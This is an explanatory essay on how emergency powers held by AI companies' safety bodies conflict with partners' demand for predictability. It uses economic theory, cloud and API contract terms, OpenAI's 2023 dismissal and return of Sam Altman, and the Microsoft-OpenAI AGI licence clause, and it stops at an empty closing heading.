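# Emergency powers of AI safety bodies and commercial partners' demand for predictability

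## Safety bodies, emergency powers and what partners want

A safety body is a board, committee, trust or public authority whose job is to prevent harm and which has no duty to pursue a company's profit. Several companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have set one up. Its powers vary by company, from delaying a new model to dismissing the chief executive. Some of these are emergency powers, which allow the body to make decisions that take effect before the people affected have had any warning. The same companies depend on commercial partners for money, computing power and business. These partners include investors, cloud providers, distributors and large customers, and they have made costly plans around the companies. They generally want to know in advance what will happen, and a body with emergency powers cannot always tell them. Whether such powers can last under pressure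 from partners is an open question.

The conflict between the two sides became public in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days under a new board (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit and later added a for-profit arm. Microsoft became its main investor and supplier of computing power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing power.

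### What an abrupt power stops

Emergency powers differ most usefully by what they bring to a halt.

| What stops | What happens | Who feels it first |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's tenure | A board removes the chief executive or another senior officer | Staff, and investors who backed that person |
| A release | A committee holds back a finished model | Distributors and customers with products planned around the launch |
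| A model in service | The company withdraws or restricts a model already in use | Customers whose products run on it, and cloud providers that resell it |
| A training run | Staff halt the computation that produces a new model | The company, which may go on paying for idle machines |
| A partner's contractual rights | A decision ends a licence or cuts off access to later technology | The partner that holds the rights |

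Some of these stops are much easier to undo than others. A laboratory can usually resume a training run from a saved copy, losing only the days in between, and a delayed release can still go ahead later. Withdrawing a model already in use disrupts whatever depends on it, and customers who move to a rival in the meantime may not come back. A dismissed chief executive can return, but that would almost certainly discredit the people who ordered the dismissal. Ending a partner's rights may do more damage than all the other stops if the partner's investment depended on those rights, even though no system is shut down.

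### The case for acting without warning, and its price

The most obvious reason to skip notice is that harm continues during the notice period. If a deployed model is helping people attack computer networks, giving customers thirty days' warning means thirty more days of attacks. Warning also gives the people affected time to organise or hide evidence. An executive who hears of a dismissal a week ahead can rally staff and investors, and one under investigation can alter records. A company can also seldom tell a few large partners about a coming withdrawal without others finding out, including users who would exploit the model more heavily in its last days.

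These reasons are stronger for some cases in the table than for others. Continuing harm is a strong reason to pull a model out of service at once but a weak reason to block a release in secret, since an unreleased model reaches no public customers. An unreleased model can still do damage inside the laboratory, so a training run may need a sudden halt. The danger that people will organise matters most in a dismissal. These reasons therefore do not justify a safety body's claim to a right to surprise everyone in every case.

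Acting abruptly creates problems beyond partners' losses. Secrecy shuts out people who might have spotted a mistake, and the body must then win support for its decision from people who have just learned that nobody consulted them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows theoretically that urgency in hierarchies shifts influence from superiors, who have little time to investigate, to subordinates who already know the facts. A safety body in a hurry may therefore depend more on the managers it is supposed to check.

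### Four demands under one word

Partners who want predictability may want one or more of four things. The first is notice, which gives them time to prepare for a change. The second is stable leadership, so that the people who made the deal are still there to keep it. The third is continuous service, meaning that the product keeps working. The fourth is settled rights, meaning licences, prices and access that no one on the other side can change alone.

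Customers mostly care about notice and continuous service. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, commits to giving at least twelve months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using. Investors care more about the company's leadership and their own rights, and they seek influence over both through the company's structure. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually take seats on a start-up's board, which give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers, and preferred shares, which often carry a veto over major corporate actions. A company's safety body may hold some of the powers that these investors expect to have.

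Only part of what partners want inherently conflicts with emergency powers. Nobody can give twelve months' notice of an emergency, but a contract can define in advance who has the right to stop what, and on which grounds. Older institutions have tried this. Clinical trials use stopping boundaries, which are statistical thresholds set in advance at which stopping the trial should be considered. Some monetary regimes have escape clauses, which allow departures from a rule in extreme circumstances at a known penalty. A partner in such a system could still be surprised by a stop, but it could price that risk when it signed.

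### Why dependence makes surprise expensive

Economists have studied business partners' fear of surprise as the hold-up problem. It begins with specific assets, Klein's (2009) term in *Asset specificity and holdups* for assets worth significantly more inside one trading relationship than outside it. Once a firm has paid for such assets, its partner can extract better terms by threatening to leave.

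*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the classic illustration, in which the owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and the purchase price, spread over time, adds another $4,000. The next-best publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can therefore push the rent down to almost $3,500 and the owner will still print, so the owner stands to lose almost $2,000 a day. If there is no second publisher nearby, the owner's only alternative is to move the press elsewhere for the equivalent of $1,000 a day on top of running costs, and the potential loss rises to $3,000 a day. The owner can also threaten the publisher. A newspaper cannot wait for its pages, so a threat to remove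 the press is credible even if removing it would be illegal.

A business that has rebuilt its software around one AI model is in much the same position as the press owner, as is a cloud provider that has built data centres to suit one developer. However, a hold-up is an attempt to gain something, whereas a safety body that withdraws a model is not seeking a better price. This makes its action easier to excuse but harder for the partner to manage. Klein notes that in theoretical models of hold-up, the party with the advantage often takes half of the value at stake, which would be $1,000 a day in the printing example. A complete stop would cost the owner the full $2,000. In the standard theory, the two sides also renegotiate and settle with a payment. The partner cannot do that here, because a safety body that accepted money to keep a dangerous model running would have abandoned its duty.

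The remaining option is to take precautions before signing. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of a Nobel lecture, gives the example of a power plant that could be built beside a coal mine. No contract can list every impurity in the coal that might matter, and if the plant has no other affordable source, the mine's owner can charge a high price for a cleaner grade. To avoid this, the plant's owner may build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs. Klein and colleagues likewise expected firms to make less specific investments and to keep standby facilities that would otherwise not be worthwhile. An AI customer can similarly build software that runs on two suppliers' models. A partner that cannot spread its dependence this way may seek compensation for the risk by paying less for its investment or setting stiffer terms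 for its computing power.

A partner may instead seek control. Hart's power plant can buy the mine and so gain residual control rights, which let it decide whatever the contract left open. An investor can get similar protection from votes that let it replace the manager. Such control often depends on events. Hart cites a study of venture capital contracts by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that voting and board rights frequently shift to the investor when earnings or net worth fall below a set figure. A safety body's emergency power also takes effect when things go badly, but accountants can verify a company's net worth far more easily than anyone can verify that a model has become too dangerous. Partners therefore have reason to distrust the trigger as well as the power.

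Long contracts do not fully prevent one party from exploiting the other's dependence, as Klein shows from the history of General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years at cost plus a margin, which protected Fisher's investment in new factories. Three years later it wanted Fisher to build plants next to its assembly lines. The contract made no provision for this, General Motors could not buy elsewhere, and Fisher consented only after General Motors had agreed to put up half of the extra capital. General Motors ended the trouble in 1926 by buying the rest of Fisher. Economists still dispute the facts of the case, and Ronald Coase, who founded this branch of economics, thought that the wish for future business usually deters such behaviour. An AI company that promises a partner uninterrupted service to reassure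 it can likewise give that partner leverage over the company when the service needs to be stopped for safety reasons.

### What the contracts allow

A notice period is the time a contract requires between announcing a change and making it. Suspension interrupts the service while the agreement stays in force, and termination ends the agreement. Force majeure excuses a party that fails to perform because of events outside its control. A take-or-pay commitment requires the buyer to pay for capacity, such as computing power, whether or not the buyer uses it. A safety exception lets one party suspend or stop the service immediately, without breaching the contract, when safety requires it.

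Suppliers' standard terms allow them to stop service suddenly. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company must give thirty days' notice to end an agreement without cause, but can end it immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service. It can also suspend access because of an attack on its services or a risk to them, a breach of its usage rules or a material rise in its costs. It only has to make "reasonable efforts" to give notice of a suspension, and accepts no liability for the resulting losses. AWS need not give its usual twelve months' notice in an emergency, or where there is a risk of harm to AWS or its services. It may also terminate immediately if its relationship with a third party whose technology it relies on ends, so a cloud provider that resells a developer's model can pass an interruption on to its customers.

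The grounds for suspension mostly concern misconduct by the customer. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 reserved the right to suspend without prior notice in a "Security Emergency", defined as use by the customer or its users that could reasonably lead to harm, a security risk or liability. None of the three suppliers explicitly lists, as a ground for suspension, a discovery that the model itself is dangerous even when customers behave well. Each might argue that its wording covers such a discovery. Even if it doesn't, the limits on damages protect the suppliers, since all three generally cap their liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. An ordinary customer therefore bears most of the cost of an unexpected suspension. A safety exception would matter most in the contracts that partners on the scale of Microsoft or Amazon can negotiate for themselves.

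It is doubtful that a supplier could rely on force majeure when its own safety body shuts down a model. AWS and OpenAI both list government action among the events that excuse a failure to perform. A decision by the company's own board or committee is much harder to describe as beyond the company's control. A supplier would therefore be excused for a shutdown ordered by a government, but might be in breach if its safety committee ordered the same shutdown.

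Both companies also exclude payment from force majeure, so payments remain due even during such an event. OpenAI's agreement comes close to take-or-pay because a customer cannot cancel a minimum commitment, and any unpaid part becomes due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it for cause. If an AI company has made a similar commitment to a cloud provider, the safety body will hear how much each day of a halted training run costs.

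### Legal power and effective power

The right to give an order and the ability to make it stick are different things. Aghion and Tirole call them formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior learns the facts about possible projects with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns them with probability *e*. The superior's expected payoff is

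*u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the gain from the project the superior would choose, *α* (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of that gain which the subordinate's favourite project yields on average, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of becoming informed. The first term describes cases in which the superior knows enough to decide. In the second, the superior knows nothing and approves what the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. Suppose that a safety committee has an unlimited veto but learns the facts for itself in only one case out of five. Its legal power is complete, while in the other four cases managers who have the facts effectively decide.

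Disobedience, like ignorance, can deprive a body of effective power. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's older definition, under which authority exists only to the extent that subordinates accept it, within an "area of acceptance". Similarly, in Hart's coal mine example, the power plant gains little by buying the mine if the mine's manager is indispensable, because the manager can still demand a high price for obeying. A board that may lawfully dismiss a chief executive has little effective power to do so if the staff would leave with the executive and investors would fund the move.

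An emergency power has survived if it is still on paper, its holder uses it when the conditions for it arise, and the decision stands against pressure to reverse it. The first test is the easiest to check, but a power can pass it and still be empty, since a company can leave a clause untouched while it redefines the trigger or gives someone else the final decision. Use is harder to judge, because outsiders can rarely tell whether an unused power met no emergency or its holder saw one and was afraid to act. Rare use is not in itself a sign of weakness; in Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior can gain by building a reputation for intervening only in matters of importance. A body fails the third test if it lifts a stop while the fault remains and the only thing to have changed is what partners or staff have threatened to do, but not if it lifts the stop because engineers have repaired the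 fault.

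## OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive without consulting anyone outside the board. A charity, OpenAI, Inc., governed all of the organisation's activities, including the for-profit arm that had taken investors' money, and the charity's directors did not answer to shareholders. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, noted during the crisis that the board did not have to consult even Microsoft. Most of the directors were independent and held no equity in OpenAI.

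Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. According to court filings that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, examined, a 2019 agreement required investors in the for-profit arm to approve "Major Decisions", with votes in proportion to the money each had put in. Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of that money, so it could block a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure.

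The board had six members that autumn. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to remove Altman, and if one of the four had changed sides, the board would have split evenly.

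Most of the detailed evidence about what followed comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed the charity's mission. A jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026, and the court ruled against Musk, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Witnesses were describing their own conduct, and Musk's lawyers had selected many of the documents to support his claims. The text messages are probably the most reliable evidence, because people wrote them before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

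### The five days

The dismissal began with complaints from inside the company. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified it started with an approach from Sutskever. Sutskever then wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the memo ran to 52 pages and that much of its evidence, including screenshots of messages, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

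On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, and they told her that night. Shortly before noon in California on Friday, she telephoned Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Her call, ten to fifteen minutes before the board told Altman, was the only warning Microsoft received.

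According to CNN, Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call that Sutskever had convened, and OpenAI announced it publicly within about half an hour. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, followed that night by Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

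By Saturday, there were reports that Altman and his allies might start a new company. The directors considered other options, including a merger with Anthropic that might have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. On Sunday, Altman returned to OpenAI's offices with a guest badge to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, was by then trying to rehire him. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

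More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too, three days after he had helped carry out the dismissal. Shear also threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

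Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The software executive Bret Taylor joined as chairman, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. As concessions to the old directors, Altman returned without a board seat and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. In a message to staff that OpenAI published the following week, Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers.

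### What Microsoft did

In its first public response, on the Friday, Microsoft said that it remained committed to "Mira and their team", as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Its private preparations began on Saturday. At 8:25 that evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., were ready to file as soon as the state office opened on Monday, and that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

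The plan would have been expensive because OpenAI's staff would have given up valuable equity by leaving. According to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost of paying them for it at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

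Nadella said the offer was meant to protect what Microsoft had already spent. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door", since Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and said that it had taken on "a massive dependency" by leaving most of the core development to OpenAI. Microsoft was in the position of Klein's printing-press owner, whose press is worth far less without one particular customer. If the researchers had scattered, Microsoft would have kept its machines and its licence to the existing technology but lost the people who were improving it. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to go to competitors.

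Nadella also told the jury that a director should have called him before the dismissal, because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", and he described the board's handling of the affair as "amateur city". Those remarks appear in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft had no contractual right to such a call, so his complaint was about courtesy and competence.

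Microsoft also influenced the choice of the new board. On Tuesday Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith in a group text what they thought of possible directors. The Microsoft executives discussed fourteen names and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The two were Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, according to an unredacted copy of the messages described by GeekWire. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

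Nadella called these views suggestions that the board could have ignored, and Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, since Summers joined the board even though Smith thought him "too risky". Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors. Even so, a commercial partner with no right to choose directors was excluding candidates because of its own competitive interests, while the charity's sitting directors were still deciding whether to resign. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024.

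Microsoft also obtained a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it had pushed for, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). The seat addressed Nadella's complaint almost exactly, because an observer who follows a board's business is hard to surprise. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, after about eight months. In its letter to OpenAI, Microsoft cited "significant progress" by the new board and confidence in the company's direction. Giving up the seat also removed a possible objection from competition regulators, who were examining the ties between the two companies. OpenAI then dropped plans for other observers and promised a new way of keeping partners and investors informed. Microsoft's lasting protection came from its contracts with OpenAI, which the two companies later rewrote.

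### Secrecy and haste

The case for secrecy rested on the directors' belief that Altman controlled what information reached them. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that for years Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented events, according to Fortune (2024). She and McCauley learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that the company had a "culture of deceit". Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had sent his memo only to the independent directors because he thought Altman would otherwise have found a way to make the discussions disappear.

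The directors also had reason to fear for their majority. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman and Brockman had proposed removing D'Angelo, giving reasons she thought were excuses, and that Altman had helped deadlock the search for new members. McCauley said that Altman had falsely quoted her as wanting Toner to leave. Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". If Toner and McCauley are right, a week's warning would have given Altman time to win over one of the four. Even without warning, he rallied staff and investors within three days.

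None of this explains why the board did so little to check its evidence. Field and Lopatto note in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Toner acknowledged the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or sought views from Microsoft, other investors or customers. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati for many of his claims without speaking to the other people involved. One claim was that Altman had misreported legal advice about whether a model needed a safety review. When a lawyer asked in the deposition whether Altman had supported or opposed that review, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time but realised in hindsight that he did not.

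At the trial, Sutskever still defended his reasons for wanting Altman gone. He criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". He had taken part in the decision, so he was partly shifting blame, but his criticism fits what other witnesses described.

It also fits the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had hurried its decision, given no "advance notice to key stakeholders", and neither investigated fully nor let Altman answer its concerns. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal was within the board's broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that the directors had not expected to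 destabilise the company.

The summary has limits as evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had gained their board seats in the settlement that brought Altman back, and McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about him. In the same announcement, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board, so the concession that had kept him off it lasted less than four months. But the summary also supports the old board, confirming that it had the right to act and had described its reasons accurately in public.

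Of the failings criticised in the summary, only the lack of notice had a serious justification, because telling Microsoft or Altman in advance could have defeated the dismissal. The directors could have questioned more witnesses quietly, prepared a fuller statement and offered Altman a hearing immediately after suspending him, all without giving anyone outside advance notice.

### Why the decision did not stand

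By the tests set out earlier, the directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but their decision did not last. They reversed it on 21 November, although nobody had investigated their complaints or found them mistaken. Witnesses and commentators have offered several explanations for the reversal, and the order of events helps to weigh them.

Nadella's complaint suggests that the lack of notice turned Microsoft against the board. However, Microsoft publicly endorsed Murati on the day it learned of the dismissal. That endorsement may have been meant mainly to calm customers, but Nadella testified, according to Field and Lopatto, that he became very concerned later, when departures turned into talk of a new company. Earlier notice might have let him warn the board about a walkout, but it might equally have let him warn Altman.

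The lack of stated reasons probably did more damage. Nadella said he never received a clear explanation, Shear demanded evidence, and Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Employees had only the phrase about candour to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Sutskever said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

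Murati's behaviour shows that an explanation would not have been enough for everyone. She had supplied much of the evidence, and she texted Altman early on Monday that the directors had taken her through all their reasons. She still wanted him back. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, which her own support would have done. In Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies closely here. The directors had formal authority, but they depended on Murati for their facts, which she gave them, and then for the cooperation of the staff, which she did not help them secure.

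Employees also had money at stake. Press reports at the time described a plan to let them sell some of their shares, which would have fallen through if the company collapsed. Their equity was worth an estimated $25 billion. This gave most of them a financial reason to stay at OpenAI whoever ran it, unless they expected it to fail without Altman. Microsoft's offer to make up their losses if they left removed that reason. Not everyone acted out of financial interest. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares when he voted for the dismissal. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

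Microsoft controlled OpenAI's computing and could have threatened to cut it off, but reports of the trial do not describe any such threat. Nadella had said in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and he testified that "below" referred to computing. He presented the remark as reassurance to customers that their service would continue even if OpenAI disappeared. The computing seems to have mattered mostly because it made Microsoft a place where the researchers could continue the same work. A new company founded by Altman would have had to find money and machines first.

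Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the charity's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said the offer made the employees' threat to leave far more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also took away the board's last resort, which was to let the company collapse. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. The remark angered many people, but it follows from the duties of a charity that exists to make AI safe and beneficial and has no obligation to keep a company alive. A board that can accept losing the company is hard to threaten,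 but after Microsoft's offer, the end of OpenAI would no longer have stopped or slowed the work. The same people would have continued it under Altman at Microsoft, where the charity's directors had no authority.

Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Four board members had supported the dismissal, and his change left three. He and Toner both described a response to the staff's threat to leave, and a commercial partner had made leaving practical. The board's silence about its reasons helps explain why so many employees joined the threat. The lack of notice explains less than the silence or the partner's role.

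### Whether safety was the reason

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Many people had assumed in November 2023 that the board acted to stop something dangerous. CNN carried an early account of a conflict between Altman, who wanted to develop AI more aggressively, and directors who wanted to move cautiously. Others speculated about a frightening technical advance, but Toner later denied that any such advance had scared the board. Shear, who had asked about the reasons before taking the job, wrote on X on the Monday after the dismissal that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

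McCauley's deposition complicates these denials. A lawyer read her a list of six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision. Half of them concerned the review of models by an internal safety board:

- Altman told the directors that this safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and McCauley regarded the statement as a misrepresentation.
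- OpenAI released a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review, and Altman did not tell the directors.
- Altman said that the legal department had exempted a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, from review, which screenshots appeared to contradict.

The others were Altman's slowness in adding a safety expert to the board, his failure to mention the coming launch of ChatGPT, and the false quotation about Toner. Altman has disputed the importance of the launch, describing ChatGPT as a "research preview" built on existing technology and saying that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. The GPT-4 Turbo incident is also weaker evidence than it looked in 2023, given what Sutskever later admitted about his knowledge of it.

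These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The directors believed they could not supervise safety through a chief executive whose reports they distrusted. They do not seem to have believed that a particular model was about to cause harm. Their distrust concerned safety indirectly, because a board that cannot find out whether a model has passed its review cannot decide whether to hold it back. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, described her own concerns as "completely management related".

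Continuing harm is the strongest reason for a board to act without notice, and none of the six incidents involved it. They had accumulated over a year or more. The board could justify acting without notice only by the danger that Altman would organise against it, which is a harder argument to make to employees and investors who trusted him. The episode does not show whether those employees and investors would have accepted a sudden decision to withdraw a model that the board had shown to be dangerous.

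Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested mostly general business leaders for OpenAI's new board. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of them had a safety background, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". The board later added Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who now chairs its safety committee.

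## The contract clause that tied Microsoft's rights to artificial general intelligence

The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023 could also end the right of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to use the company's future technology. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that does most paid work better than people do, and the board decided when AGI had arrived. The board never declared that it had, and between 2023 and 2026 the two companies rewrote the clause until it had almost no effect.

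### How the clause worked

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another $1 billion. OpenAI said at the time that it needed money for computing power but did not want to change its focus by building a product, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), identifies that phrase as the earliest public trace of the restriction.

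The contract stayed secret until it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. The 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles published in 2018. It suits a charter better than a contract because it doesn't specify how much autonomy is "highly" autonomous or how to count "most" work, so two honest boards could have disagreed about whether the same system qualified.

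TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft could then have kept using the models it already had but risked losing all later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, so Microsoft would have had no quick way to replace its models as they aged.

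OpenAI intended the clause to keep a company like Microsoft from misusing such a powerful technology. However, a declaration of AGI would not have switched off a model or halted a training run. OpenAI could have kept developing the system that triggered the clause and selling it to everyone else.

### The $100 billion test

In 2023, when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion, the companies made a new agreement with a second condition. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The technology publication The Information reported these terms in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the condition added to the older definition rather than replacing it, and OpenAI did not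 expect its first annual profit until 2029.

The figure probably reflects the limits OpenAI placed on investors' returns. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave the company a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, California Insider reported from the trial. From 2025 the target was to rise by 20 per cent a year until OpenAI met it. Four increases would have taken it to about $191 billion, before any adjustment for inflation. If the profit test followed what investors were owed, the threshold for AGI was rising at a similar rate. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had doubted as early as 2019 that such limits meant much. In emails that GeekWire examined, she told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies.

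The new test greatly benefited Microsoft. The 2019 wording would have allowed the board to cut Microsoft off before it had recovered its investment, but the 2023 wording made the board wait until OpenAI's systems could pay every early investor in full. The test measured when Microsoft could afford to lose its licence, which may not be when the technology becomes dangerous. A model that helps people make weapons might never earn enough to meet the test.

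The test left some uncertainty because it relied on a forecast of a system's profits, which the two companies could dispute. It is also unclear how much Microsoft could still have lost from a declaration. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that its access to OpenAI's intellectual property and its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue "for the duration of our contract through 2030" (Microsoft, 2025). That month, Microsoft also stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider under an agreement between the companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

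Microsoft nevertheless seems to have taken the clause seriously. It reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and observers saw the board's power as leverage over the partnership, according to Fortune (2025). Some OpenAI executives reportedly also saw it as a way to get a better contract. This weakened the clause as a safety measure, because OpenAI stood to gain commercially from a declaration. Microsoft would have had good reason to treat even a sincere declaration as a negotiating tactic.

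### The exchange of October 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would abandon its capped-profit structure, and it later decided to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. It needed Microsoft's consent because Microsoft's veto over "Major Decisions" covered the conversion, as the Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified. A funding round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank also depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025. Each company could therefore hurt the other, but Microsoft's power was much easier to use. Microsoft could refuse without anyone having to establish that a vague condition had been met, and OpenAI would lose money if it waited.

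The companies signed a preliminary agreement in September and completed the deal on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, so the panel could block a declaration but not issue one, although GeekWire described the panel as making the declaration. The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, what evidence they would need or how long they could take. In *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, an issue of his newsletter Sources, the journalist Alex Heath called the arrangement "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

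Because of the panel, Microsoft would also have learned of a declaration while the experts were still considering it, and would have kept collecting its share of revenue until they finished. Even if they verified the declaration, Microsoft would have lost much less than before. Its licence to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It would have lost only its exclusive rights, its revenue share and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was due to end in 2030 anyway.

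Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 per cent in the new corporation, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would face limits on computing power, though the companies set these well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

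OpenAI gained its new structure and more freedom to work with others. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, and within six days OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon's AWS. OpenAI could also develop some products jointly with other companies and release certain models for anyone to download. Its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build its models into their software, remained exclusive to Azure except for US national security customers, whom OpenAI could serve on any cloud.

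### From "unchanged" to "greater predictability"

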